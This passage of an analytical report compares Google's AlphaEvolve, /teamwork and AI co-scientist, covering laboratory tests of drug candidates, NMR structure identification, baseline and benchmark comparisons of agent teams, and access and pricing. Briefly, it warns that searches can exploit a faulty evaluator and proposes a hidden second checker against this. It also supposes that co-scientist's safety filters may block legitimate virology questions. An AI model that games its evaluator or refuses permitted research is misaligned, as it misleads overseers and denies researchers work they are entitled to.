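| TPU circuit (AlphaEvolve) | Some bits in one circuit | The existing design | Google's chip designers |
| Operating system (/teamwork) | Everything, from one prompt | None | Google, by running the game |
| RISC-V simulator (/teamwork) | A whole new program | Reference hardware | Google, by starting xv6 and comparing cycles |
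| Eigen and ParlayHash (/teamwork) | Parts of two libraries | The earlier versions | The libraries' maintainers |
| Zircon (/teamwork) | About three quarters of a kernel | The original kernel | Its unit tests and ARM hardware |
| libgav1 (/teamwork) | A whole decoder | The original decoder | Comparison of output and speed |

A bigger task does not necessarily bring a bigger benefit. The scheduling rule is only a few lines long, but it frees up 0.7% of the computing capacity in one of the world's largest fleets of computers. The benefit of a Rust version of Zircon will depend on whether Google uses it in products and how many security flaws it then avoids, which will take years to measure. KIberblick notes that Google gave no token counts or prices for either of the November rewrites, so the $917 operating system is a poor guide to what a job of that size would cost.

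The two systems can also do parts of the same job. Once the libgav1 agents had a decoder with the right output, they had to make it faster without changing that output. AlphaEvolve could have taken on this problem if it had been given the working Rust decoder. TPU kernels are another area of overlap, and Google Research linked its November post to an account of Argon's work on them and on trillion-edge graphs. A graph here is a network of points connected by edges. Storing a trillion edges as pairs of eight-byte numbers takes 16 terabytes, so a program that processes such a graph normally has to divide it among many machines, and a faster kernel is only part of the work.

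Small changes are easier to inspect and undo. Novikov and colleagues preferred AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg's scoring to a trained neural network, partly because engineers could read the rule, predict what it would do and debug it. If it had caused trouble, they could have put the old rule back. Replacing a kernel is harder to reverse, because once engineers start adding features to the Rust version, the C++ version falls out of date.

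## Results in biology and chemistry, checked in the laboratory or only by computer

Most of the laboratory evidence for Google's three systems comes from AI co-scientist, and all of it is biomedical. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) describes three projects. Scientists looked for drugs against a blood cancer, drugs against liver scarring, and an explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between bacterial species. In the first two, they tested the system's ideas on living human cells. In the third, they already had the answer from their own experiments and wanted to see whether the system would reach it.

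### Known drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia

Acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) is an aggressive cancer in which immature blood cells multiply out of control. The researchers wanted to find new uses for existing drugs, so they gave AI co-scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 cancer types, which makes 78,200 possible pairs.

For AML, oncologists picked five of the 30 top-ranked drugs, favouring those that might act on several processes, such as inflammation and cell growth. The laboratory used four lines of AML cells from different subtypes of the disease, and a control line, TK6, of non-cancerous white blood cells. The control matters because many substances kill leukaemia cells in a dish, but a useful drug has to harm them at a dose that spares healthy cells.

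Three of the five drugs worked in cell cultures: binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin. A drug's IC50 is the concentration that cuts cell growth by half, so a lower figure means a stronger drug. Binimetinib, which doctors use against melanoma, had an IC50 as low as 2 nanomolar in the AML lines other than NOMO-1, and a much higher one in TK6.

A trial published in 2019 had already tested binimetinib in AML and found that it did little for heavily treated patients whose cancer carried mutations in the RAS genes. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge this but answer that AI co-scientist proposed a different use, as part of a patient's first treatment, when the drug might affect how the disease responds to chemotherapy. The dish experiment gave the cells binimetinib alone, so it did not test that proposal. When the researchers later asked the system which patients the drug would suit, it picked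 frail people who had already had many treatments. Its reason was sensible, since binimetinib avoids a dangerous interaction with common antifungal drugs, but these patients seem very similar to those the drug did little for in the 2019 trial.

### A candidate without earlier evidence

The second round addressed the objection about known drugs more directly. The researchers asked for candidates that nobody had tried against AML, even in a laboratory, and gave the system no expert comments or outside data on cancer cells. They describe this as a test without oversight, though experts reviewed the ranked list and chose the top three for testing.

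One of the three, KIRA6, worked. It blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with stress. According to the system's own review, scientists had already studied IRE1α in AML, though not with KIRA6, and the idea was moderately novel. KIRA6 is a research compound, not an approved medicine, so "repurposing" is a loose description.

| Cells | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomolar) | Sensitivity compared with the control |
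|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (AML) | 10 | 18 times as high |
| NOMO-1 (AML) | 144 | 1.25 times as high |
| TK6 (control) | 180 | |
| HL-60 (AML) | 870 | About a fifth |
| MOLM-13 (AML) | 1,750 | About a tenth |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap in KG-1a and suggest that KIRA6 may work best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells. But in two of the four AML lines, KIRA6 harmed the healthy control cells at a lower dose than it harmed the cancer cells. A doctor would need to know in advance which patients had the KG-1a type of disease, and one cell line is not much evidence for defining that type.

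The other two compounds, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had little effect on MOLM-13 cells, the line on which KIRA6 was also weakest.

### Combinations of drugs

The system also proposed drug combinations, which doctors often use to treat cancer. There are far too many to test them all, since 2,300 drugs make more than 2.6 million pairs. The laboratory tested seven of the system's suggestions on two AML cell lines.

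One measure of whether two drugs help each other is the combination index:

CI = a/A + b/B

Here A and B are the doses at which each drug alone produces a given effect, and a and b are the doses that produce it together. Suppose it takes 100 nanomolar of one drug alone to halve growth, or 200 of the other. If 25 of the first and 50 of the second halve growth together, the index is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. An index below 1 counts as synergy, and one above 1 means that the drugs interfere with each other's effects.

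The combinations were mostly synergistic in MOLM-13 cells, but showed a mix of synergy and antagonism in KG-1a cells, which resist chemotherapy. Gottweis and colleagues think genetic differences between the two lines probably explain the difference, and they call for further studies. These results mean a combination that helps patients with one form of AML could be counterproductive for those with another.

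### How much the experts contributed

Oncologists chose which five drugs to test, so the three successes reflect their judgement as well as the system's ranking. Nobody knows how many of the 25 drugs they passed over would have worked. The article reports no comparison group, such as five drugs that oncologists picked without the system, so readers cannot tell how much the ranking raised the success rate.

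Gottweis and colleagues say that they built the system to work with scientists and that testing its hypotheses on a large scale is infeasible. They also measured how much time the experts spent. In the AML study, a clinician took less than an hour to write the research goal, and the final review took about three hours. That is little time if it replaces days or weeks of reading, as the participating scientists say it does.

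The researchers acknowledge that results from cells in a dish may not hold in patients, and they call the experiments a "biological reality check" before more expensive studies. A drug that works on cells may not reach a patient's tumour at a high enough dose, may damage other organs, or may fail because the surrounding bone marrow protects the cancer.

### Liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. Researchers asked AI co-scientist to suggest epigenetic changes that might drive it and drugs that act on those changes. Epigenetic changes are chemical changes that switch genes on or off without altering the DNA sequence. Experts selected three top-ranked hypotheses, each with its own target.

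The laboratory tested drugs for all three targets on hepatic organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells, and used live imaging to follow the organoids. Drugs for two of the three targets significantly reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. Yuan Guan and colleagues published the full study in *Advanced Science* in 2025. An organoid is a better model than a single type of cell because several types interact in it, but it still differs greatly from a liver that has been scarring for twenty years.

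One of the effective drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the United States as a cancer treatment. Gottweis and colleagues present this as an example of the system's ability to make unexpected connections between diseases. The connection was perhaps less unexpected than they suggest, because vorinostat blocks enzymes called histone deacetylases, and researchers reported in 1999 that another drug of this kind, trichostatin A, stopped rat liver cells from turning into scar-forming cells. The organoid result is still useful because it adds evidence in human tissue for an approved drug.

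### How genetic elements spread between bacteria

The third project concerns cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that can carry genes for antibiotic resistance from one bacterium to another. They travel in particles like those of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail can usually attach to only a few kinds of bacteria, yet scientists had found cf-PICIs in many species.

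José Penadés, Tiago Costa and colleagues at Imperial College London had worked out why cf-PICIs exist in so many bacterial species. A cf-PICI makes its own head but can use tails from different phages, and each kind of tail lets it enter different bacteria. Before publishing, they asked AI co-scientist the same question. After two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with a variety of phage tails to reach more hosts.

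Matching an unpublished result is a good test in one respect, because the system could not have looked up the full answer, but much of this answer had already been published. In 2023 Penadés's group published a paper showing that cf-PICIs take their tails from phages, and New Scientist reported in 2025 that the researchers had given the system that paper. The group had assumed that cf-PICIs could use only tails made inside the same cell, and the unpublished result was that they could also pick up tails outside it. Penadés told the magazine that the pieces had all been published separately and that the system had put them together.

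That reply seems fair, but it also narrows the claim. Combining published findings is a large part of scientific work, and the assumption that misled the experts did not hold the system back. But the people who wrote the question knew that it had an answer and which earlier work was relevant. The same problem affects the rediscovery of the Erdős counterexample.

The two Imperial papers appeared in *Cell* in 2025, one on the biology and one on the comparison with AI. In this bacterial project, the experiments came before the system's answer, so they confirm its hypothesis but were not prompted by it. A caption in the *Nature* paper says that laboratory experiments "subsequently verified" all the system's hypotheses. That gets the order wrong for the bacterial project, and it omits that four of the eight single drugs did little or nothing against AML cells.

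### Beyond the three projects

Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out that most of AI co-scientist's hypotheses were simple ones about whether a drug would treat a disease, and that Google presented only biological data, although it says the system will also work for physics. The other assistant in the headline, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, can evaluate data from certain kinds of experiments, whereas scientists did that work for AI co-scientist.

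*Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing* describes AI co-scientist as a workflow that includes laboratory tests. The projects did include these tests, but people ran them. Gottweis and colleagues list connecting the system to automated laboratories as future work.

Google DeepMind also mentions work on plant immunity and an early version for organisations such as the drug company Daiichi Sankyo and Bayer Crop Science. A strong result on plants would be especially informative because, unlike a list of partners, it would show that the method works outside medicine on questions like the one about wheat.

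### The chemistry result from /teamwork

Google Research named chemistry among the fields in its November post on /teamwork. It was almost certainly referring to a result that 雷峰网 described in December, along with the same video decoder figures as in the post. A team of 30 agents identified molecules from their nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra, and its first answer was exactly right 95% of the time.

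Molecules are too small to see under an ordinary microscope, so chemists work out their structure from indirect signals. In NMR, a strong magnet and radio waves make the atoms in a sample give off signals that depend on their surroundings. Ethanol and dimethyl ether, for example, both contain two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen. Ethanol's hydrogens sit in three different surroundings, so they give three groups of signals with strengths in the ratio 3:2:1. In dimethyl ether, all six hydrogens have the same surroundings and give a single signal. Larger molecules can produce dozens of overlapping signals. Anthropic's *Making Claude a chemist* calls matching signals to atoms one of the most time-consuming steps in making new compounds.

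The task suits /teamwork well because agents can propose different structures, and a simulator can predict the spectrum of each one and reject those that do not match the measured spectrum. Google's team used a simulator constrained by the laws of physics, which presumably served as the falsifier. This check is much stronger than a debate between agents, because the signals predicted for a wrong structure are usually in the wrong places.

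But it cannot distinguish some molecules. Two mirror-image molecules give identical spectra under normal conditions, even though one may be a medicine and the other useless or harmful. The spectra of some other pairs differ by less than the simulator's error.

The meaning of the 95% score also depends on the test. *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* reports that a single agent scored 71% on the Alberts dataset, a result comparable to that of graduate students in chemistry. The gap of 24 percentage points is evidence about teamwork only if both systems faced equally difficult molecules. Researchers also often use computed spectra for such tests because they are cheaper than measured ones. Measured spectra contain noise, impurities and signals from the solvent, so agents would probably score lower on them than on computed spectra.

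No published account reports that anyone tested the team's answers in the laboratory. When chemists already know a molecule's structure, comparing the answer with that structure is enough. For an unknown substance, a chemist could make the proposed molecule and compare its spectrum with the original's, or grow a crystal and locate its atoms with X-rays. The result shows that the agents can interpret experimental data, which would save chemists a lot of time, but they did not discover a new compound or reaction.

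### A reaction that did reach the bench

A Google model did help to discover a reaction that autumn, apparently without /teamwork. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* credits Gemini 4 and the company's Maria system, which combines AI, reaction data and an automated laboratory. The reaction takes place in one vessel. It joins an amine and an aldehyde, two common types of molecule, through a nitrogen atom, then removes the nitrogen so that the two parts connect directly, carbon to carbon. Chemists use such structures as starting points for drugs.

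*ИИ спланировал 384 химических эксперимента за 30 минут*, a Ukrainian news report, says that work on removing the nitrogen began on 2 October. Gemini and Maria had a concept after three days, and by 12 October they had a plan for 384 experiments, which they wrote in 30 minutes. Chemists then checked and corrected the plan. The first experiments did not go as expected, but the project still took only 31 days. Сизов (2026), in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, adds that automated equipment ran the experiments and that the project still needed people.

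*Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that most of the products do not appear in two large catalogues of compounds. This suggests that the reaction can make compounds chemists have not yet explored, though it doesn't show that any of them would make a good drug. Unlike the NMR result, this project included experiments, so when the first attempts disappointed, the system and the chemists had to account for how the chemicals actually behaved.

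Much of the credit may belong to the laboratory. In June, Molecule.one had published a similar project with OpenAI, in which GPT-5.4 and Maria improved a different reaction. Molecule.one does not describe the October work as another success for /teamwork, although it used Gemini 4 and came out two weeks after the November post.

### Science Skills

Science Skills, the bundle of connections to scientific databases and tools, is also separate from /teamwork. It runs in Antigravity, where an ordinary agent can use it without a team. Google extended it several times in the autumn.

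Tian, Bileschi and colleagues (2026), in *Google Antigravity*, present a method for finding antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that may kill bacteria, and ranking them after evaluating their structures. They say the process takes hours. In early November, Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity*, described tools that search for compounds and propose new macrocycles (ring-shaped molecules). The proposed rings are stiffened, which can help a molecule hold the right shape to bind its target. These molecules still have to be made and tested to see whether they bind.

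*Identifying Molecules with Mass Spec Skills for Antigravity* (Brunck, Ganscha and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem close to the one in /teamwork's NMR result. A tandem mass spectrometer breaks molecules apart and weighs the fragments, and Gemini works with established software to infer the original molecule. The latest additions, introduced in *Google Antigravity* (Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues, 2026), are Dataset Curator and Citation Checker, which help scientists assemble datasets and verify citations, respectively.

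A /teamwork team could presumably use these tools too, and a ranked list of peptides would be a suitable output, though still a list of predictions.

### Why a computed answer is weaker

A simulation includes only what people knew to put in it. If a peptide kills bacteria but also bursts human blood cells, a program that models only bacteria will rank it highly. Cells in a dish respond to everything the peptide does, including effects that nobody thought of. Experiments also go wrong, through contamination or bad luck, but they can contradict the assumptions behind a hypothesis, which a program built on the same assumptions can't do.

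Even an accurate program produces many false leads when real successes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 peptides kill a particular bacterium. A program that recognises 90% of the good ones and wrongly accepts 5% of the rest would select 90 good peptides and 495 useless ones. The shortlist is valuable because it raises the share of good peptides from 1% to about 15%, but it would be wrong to announce all 585 as new antibiotics. Selecting only the highest-scoring peptides may not solve this, because a search for high scores also finds the peptides that the program overrates most. The same problem occurs when AlphaEvolve uses a faulty evaluator.

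A database match can show that the fragments of an unknown molecule weigh the same as those of a known one, but the unknown molecule may still be a close relative that is missing from the database. A match can also confirm that a paper contains the sentence someone cites, but the paper may be wrong. Gottweis and colleagues warn that AI co-scientist can pass on published findings that nobody could reproduce.

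Success in the laboratory doesn't guarantee that a drug will help patients. Binimetinib was effective against AML cells in a dish at very low concentrations, but it had done little for the patients in the trial years earlier.

These differences limit what Google can claim for /teamwork as a tool for science in general. In three of the four fields in the November post (mathematics, systems software and machine-learning engineering), a computer can do most of the checking. The fourth is chemistry, where the result comes from the part of the field most like the other three: the measurements already exist and each molecule has one right answer. None of the four fields is biology. AI co-scientist has covered a narrower range so far, but some of its ideas have held up in tests on living cells.

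If a /teamwork team found a gene that only the hardy wheat carries, the plant biologist would still have to switch it off in some plants, grow them in dry soil beside unaltered ones, and wait a season to see which survived.

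## Comparisons that test whether the team of agents adds anything

Testing what a team adds requires running the same model alone and in a team, with the same amount of computing. A single agent that stops after ten minutes will lose to a team that works for two days, but it might have done just as well if it had also worked for two days.

Google's showcase results rarely include a single-agent baseline. An older model failed to build the operating system, which shows that the model matters, but not what one agent with the newer model could have built alone.

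### AlphaEvolve against simpler searches

In an ablation, researchers switch off one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. Novikov and colleagues did this for AlphaEvolve on two problems: matrix multiplication and fitting as many spheres as possible around a central sphere so that they all touch it. One version always went back to the starting program instead of building on better ones. Others had no background material in their prompts, could not improve their own instructions, could change only part of the program, or used only a small language model. Each version did worse than the full system.

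These ablations show that AlphaEvolve's parts improve its results, but not that a much simpler program would do worse. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether it would in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, using nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. Because AlphaEvolve's code is not public, they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system, in its place. Every method ran on Gemini 2.5 models with a budget of $20 per problem.

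The first baseline uses the model to generate many separate programs and keeps the best. The second generates a batch, gives the model a random selection of the programs that ran, and generates another batch. Unlike AlphaEvolve, neither favours high-scoring programs when choosing what to build on.

The first baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second on six. The second also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, although AlphaEvolve's runs probably cost more. For 26 circles in a square, the second baseline reached a total radius of 2.63590, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. On the sphere problem, both baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. A $20 test cannot show whether this lead came from a better search, a longer one or more expert help.

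How people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. On one problem, AlphaEvolve and the three tested methods lowered a limit from 0.3523 to only 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and the three methods all reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the best known circle packing in three of three runs with the advice and one of three without it.

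The study ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck could have decided some of the comparisons. But Gideoni and colleagues point to later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found a very simple pipeline competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs.

*CodeEvolve* (2025), which introduces another open system, also had to compare its system's results with AlphaEvolve's reported numbers. Anyone has been able to run AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud since July 2026, so a direct test is now possible.

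### AI co-scientist's ratings against known answers

Gottweis and colleagues tested AI co-scientist on GPQA, a very hard set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The system produced several answers to each question. They found that higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated one was right 78.4% of the time.

So the ratings are informative about correctness, at least where a question has a short answer that the model may partly know. It is less clear whether the tournament is worth the computation it uses. Taking the most common of several answers uses much less computation and is hard to beat. When Gideoni and colleagues tested automated searches for the best way to organise model calls on competition mathematics, every arrangement the searches initially found did worse on new questions than a simple majority vote.

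Gottweis and colleagues also asked experts to rank AI co-scientist's output against that of three ordinary models on 11 research goals. AI co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best. Random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5, so the experts showed only a slight preference, on a small number of goals.

### Teamwork's 71% on TCSBench

In August, Google announced that Teamwork with Gemini 3.7 Flash had scored 71% on TCSBench. An earlier pair of models had reportedly scored 67.7%. Both runs used a team, so the difference mostly reflects the change of models. The difference is also only ten tasks out of 300.

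The benchmark, described in *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026), has 300 tasks taken from papers at the three main conferences in theoretical computer science between 2020 and 2026. Each task gives a system the definitions and earlier results it needs, followed by a statement to prove. The builders can make a task harder by hiding intermediate results, such as a lemma that the theorem depends on, so that the system has to discover and prove them as well.

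Fourteen of the 16 authors list Google as an affiliation, including Mirrokni, who wrote the November post on /teamwork. The grader is also a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash. It compares each proof with the published one four times, and the proof passes if at least three of the verdicts are favourable. The grader agreed with human experts on over 90% of 100 proofs, but the researchers seem to have tuned its instructions on those same proofs, so it may do worse on others.

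The paper reports results for Colosseum, the system behind the Long Proof pattern. One of them is exactly 71%, so it is almost certainly the score Google announced, although the paper never mentions Teamwork.

| System | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 91 | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think | 156 | 52% |
| Colosseum with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 162 | 54.0% |
| Colosseum with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 165 | 55.0% |
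| GPT 5.6 Pro | 204 | 68% |
| Colosseum with both Gemini models | 213 | 71.0% |

The first and third rows compare the same model alone and inside Colosseum, a comparison that Google's announcement lacked. The model solved 71 more tasks inside Colosseum, a large gain. But Colosseum makes many more calls to the model, and Paparas and colleagues do not compare costs. Deep Think, which also spends more computing on each problem, came within six tasks of Colosseum. Much of the gain may therefore come from extra computing rather than from using a team. The paper gives no score for Gemini 3.7 Flash alone, so how much the team added to that newer model is unknown.

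The 71% score combined one run on each of two models, so Gemini 3.7 Flash did not reach it by itself either, as Google's wording suggests. Both runs solved the same 110 tasks, and only one run produced a correct proof for another 107. To choose between the proofs, Colosseum had the second model criticise the first model's proof eight times, and it switched to the second model's proof if at most half of the critiques were favourable. This rule picked a correct proof in 103 of the 107 cases, whereas choosing at random would have given a total score of about 55%.

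That result is relevant to the concern that agents share one another's mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a poor judge of its own proofs, and when it accepted one, its verdicts were nearly always unanimous. Critiques by a different model separated correct proofs from incorrect ones much better. A team that mixes models may therefore gain more from its reviewers than a team made up of copies of one model.

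Paparas and colleagues also tried other cutoffs for switching, which gave scores from 68.3% to 71.0%. The published figure is the top of that range, and the bottom is level with GPT 5.6 Pro. On 300 tasks, two equally good systems could easily differ by several points by chance, so the lead over GPT 5.6 Pro is weak evidence of a real difference.

Even a "single model" may combine several models. Scientific American describes ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, an earlier model in the same line, as several models in one framework. Limits on computing can also affect scores a lot. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored about 33%, but it ran out of tokens on 162 of the 300 tasks. It was right on about 71% of the tasks it finished, which were probably the easier ones.

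### AI co-mathematician

Google had reported a similar gain in May 2026 with AI co-mathematician, a system in which agents and a person work together on mathematical research. It scored 48% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. Its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19%. As with Colosseum, the team of agents used more computation than the model alone.

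Single models have since nearly saturated a revised version of that tier. The system was still useful in May, because it gave mathematicians abilities that no single model would have for some months. But its score of 48% was 29 points above a model that Google has since replaced, and that lead is weak evidence of how much better a team would do than the model's successor.

### What other companies' teams gained

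More tests of this kind exist for coding agents. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with a main agent that could delegate to others. Both had to build whole programs from specifications, which were then checked with hidden tests. On randomly chosen tasks, delegation raised the share of tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost.

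The team's advantage over a lone agent was larger on hard tasks, and Zhang looked for the reasons. Some tasks came with a working reference program. When a lone agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was told in one added sentence to try that program first, it achieved most of the team's gain at a fraction of the cost. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which checked its own work more, the team's advantage was smaller.

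On long runs, a single agent also made faster early progress when it periodically opened a new session with an empty conversation than when it kept going in the old one. /teamwork does something similar when an Orchestrator hands over to a successor, but one agent can evidently get this benefit without a team. Teams did write more modular code, with more files and shorter functions, which might make it easier to maintain.

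Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares teams with single agents, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium and maximum reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. The difference in score was statistically significant only for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. Raising a single agent's reasoning effort was an alternative worth considering.

TeamBench, which includes a Google model, assigns the roles of planner, executor and verifier to separate agents and compares the full team with a single agent.

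| Model | Alone | Full team |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.3 | 28.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.8 | 28.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2 | 28.9 |

All of these scores are multiples of one ninetieth, so the leaderboard probably has 90 tasks, which would mean Gemini improved by only one task. The team more than doubled the score of Haiku, the weakest model here, but lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's. Removing the planner from Gemini's team while keeping the other roles cut the score to 16.7, well below Gemini's score alone.

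*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for teams. It compares agents that share their findings in a common folder with the same number of agents working separately, which is a fairer baseline than one agent. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, a team succeeded about as often as a group of separate agents four times its size, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. Even the largest team solved only about 8% of the tasks.

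Two further tests used problems of the kind that AlphaEvolve takes on. In one, four agents had to pack irregular shapes made of squares. They scored 0.922 working together, compared with a best of 0.893 working separately and a previous record of 0.894. In the other, agents had to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with high accuracy. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best separate agent and 2,461 for the best human entry.

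Separate agents may do better when computing is scarce or when nothing shows whether the work is progressing. A team working on the wheat question would have the second problem.

### When splitting the work makes things worse

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the computing budget held fixed. On financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and competitors separately, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than the single agent. On a planning task in which each step changes what is possible next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent.

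Coordination also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is only a rough guide, since GPT-5.4 Mini did worse with a team on TeamBench despite starting from a much lower score. But it is consistent with the large gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which started at 30% on TCS-Bench and 19% on FrontierMath. A coordinator also limited the spread of mistakes, with errors growing about fourfold under central control, as in /teamwork, compared with 17-fold when agents worked separately.

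Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, found that teams follow laws that engineers already use for groups of computers. The best known is Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job can run in parallel on n workers, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 80% of the physicists' simulation work can run in parallel, four agents would finish it 2.5 times as fast as one. Using 93 agents would make it only 4.8 times as fast, because the other 20% still has to be done in order. These figures leave out the time agents spend reading one another's reports.

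KIberblick reports that Google reached a similar conclusion after analysing old runs while developing /boost. Alternating between writing and revising code had worked better than dividing tightly linked code among parallel agents. Google gave no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. The finding is compatible with the phase of "parallel execution" in Google's documentation for /boost, because several agents can each attempt the whole task without splitting it. It also suggests that translating modules in order of dependence, as in the Rewrite pattern, was the right choice.

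### A fair test of the three systems

Nobody appears to have published a test of /teamwork, AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist on the same problems with equal budgets. Issue *No. 023* of Torres's newsletter lists an August paper in which Google extended AI co-scientist to full research cycles, including control of laboratory equipment. The extended system designed a way of organising model calls that beat six leading models on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. This result tests the design but doesn't show whether another system would have found one as good for the same money.

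A three-way test would need problems that all three systems can attempt, which in practice means problems with an evaluator, such as improving a cache replacement rule. AlphaEvolve and /teamwork would both return a program. AI co-scientist returns text, so an ordinary coding agent would have to implement its top-ranked idea. The same coding agent should also implement an idea picked at random from AI co-scientist's list, to show whether the ranking helped.

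All three systems should run on the same model. AlphaEvolve and /teamwork both support Gemini 4 Argon, but Google would probably have to set up AI co-scientist to use it. Each system should get the same budget per problem, background reading, evaluator and hours of expert help. Expert help matters because a better formulation of the problem improved results more than any search method did in the tests by Gideoni and colleagues. The organisers should keep a second, stricter checker private and use it only on the final answers, so that a program would gain nothing by exploiting the evaluator.

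The test should compare the three systems with two baselines. One is a single agent that has the whole budget, is told to check its work and may start fresh sessions. The other is a group of agents that never communicate. Running all five on 30 problems, three times each, would take 450 runs and cost $45,000 in computing at $100 a run. Thirty problems would reveal only large differences, but those are what a research group would want to know about before choosing a system.

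Problems with an automated evaluator suit AlphaEvolve best, so the test would also need to cover proofs and hypotheses. For proofs, it could compare /teamwork with the single agent on *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from researchers at Amazon and two universities that is separate from Google's similarly named one. Its 398 tasks come from 138 conference papers published in 2026, so models are less likely to have seen the proofs in training. For hypotheses, biologists could supply questions whose answers they have found but not yet published, as the Imperial group did, and judge the replies without knowing which system wrote them. Some of the questions should be ones whose obvious answer turned out to be wrong.

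Outsiders can organise such a test only with systems they can access. A recent contest on unpublished mathematical problems admitted only publicly available models, and Nature reported that this ruled out Aletheia, Google's specialised mathematics system.

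## Who can use each system, and what it costs

By December 2026, people outside Google could use all three systems in some form, but the systems were not always practical to use. A researcher might have to wait for a place, write an evaluator first, or have a team of agents stop halfway because the week's quota had run out.

### AI co-scientist

AI co-scientist was first available to trusted testers, whom Gottweis and Natarajan invited in February 2025. On 19 May 2026, Google DeepMind announced that individual researchers would get access over the coming weeks through Hypothesis Generation, an experimental tool on the Google Labs website. They had to register their interest first. Neither this announcement nor the one Kohli and Matias published with it gave a price, an expected wait or criteria for choosing applicants.

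Organisations could get access separately through a private preview on Google Cloud. By May, the preview included the US national laboratories, and Google DeepMind hoped to admit more partners soon.

The system's safety filters may still block some questions from researchers who have access. For example, a virologist with a legitimate question about a dangerous virus could presumably trigger them.

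### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 AlphaEvolve was mainly a tool for Google's own engineers, although Google DeepMind invited academics to register for a planned early-access programme. Companies could join a private preview on Google Cloud from December 2025. In May 2026 Kohli and Matias wrote that one of them, the payments company Klarna, was using AlphaEvolve to improve its machine-learning models. AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google Cloud customers since 9 July 2026.

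Scientists can also get access through Computational Discovery on Google Labs. Google began opening it in May 2026, also by registration, and suggested using it for work such as solar forecasting and epidemiology.

The model calls for an AlphaEvolve-style search can be cheap. Gideoni and colleagues spent $20 per problem when they tested similar systems. The evaluator may cost more, because users run it on their own machines. If each candidate van planner takes six minutes to test, 1,000 candidates need 100 hours of computing.

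### /teamwork

On 19 May 2026, Google offered the /teamwork preview only to subscribers on the $200-a-month AI Ultra plan. Google opened it to all paid plans on 4 June, after users had built projects with more than 100 subagents (Mohan, 2026). The cheapest paid plan costs about $20 a month, about 90% less than AI Ultra. Mohan warned that the preview "can consume lots of tokens".

The access rules were not always clear to customers. In the forum thread *The /teamwork-preview slash command*, a user quoted documentation describing the command as exclusive to the Ultra plan, but could not tell whether that meant the plan that cost $345 a month in Australia.

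Some organisations lost access that summer. In a notice quoted in the forum thread *Antigravity seems to be soft-deprecated*, Google told customers of Workspace, its office software, that their AI Ultra add-on would end. The add-on, which included Antigravity, ended on 7 July 2026 for flexible plans and at the next renewal for annual ones. By November, companies could get Antigravity through Google Cloud from $30 per user per month, according to KIberblick.

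At the launch on 13 November, Google said outside users could run /teamwork with Gemini 4 models immediately. KIberblick noted two days later that neither the announcement nor Antigravity's pricing page specified which plan users needed. Antigravity has a free plan, but the June expansion had covered only paid plans.

Antigravity also has age and country limits. When it launched in November 2025, users had to be at least 18 and in a supported country.

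### Free access for academics

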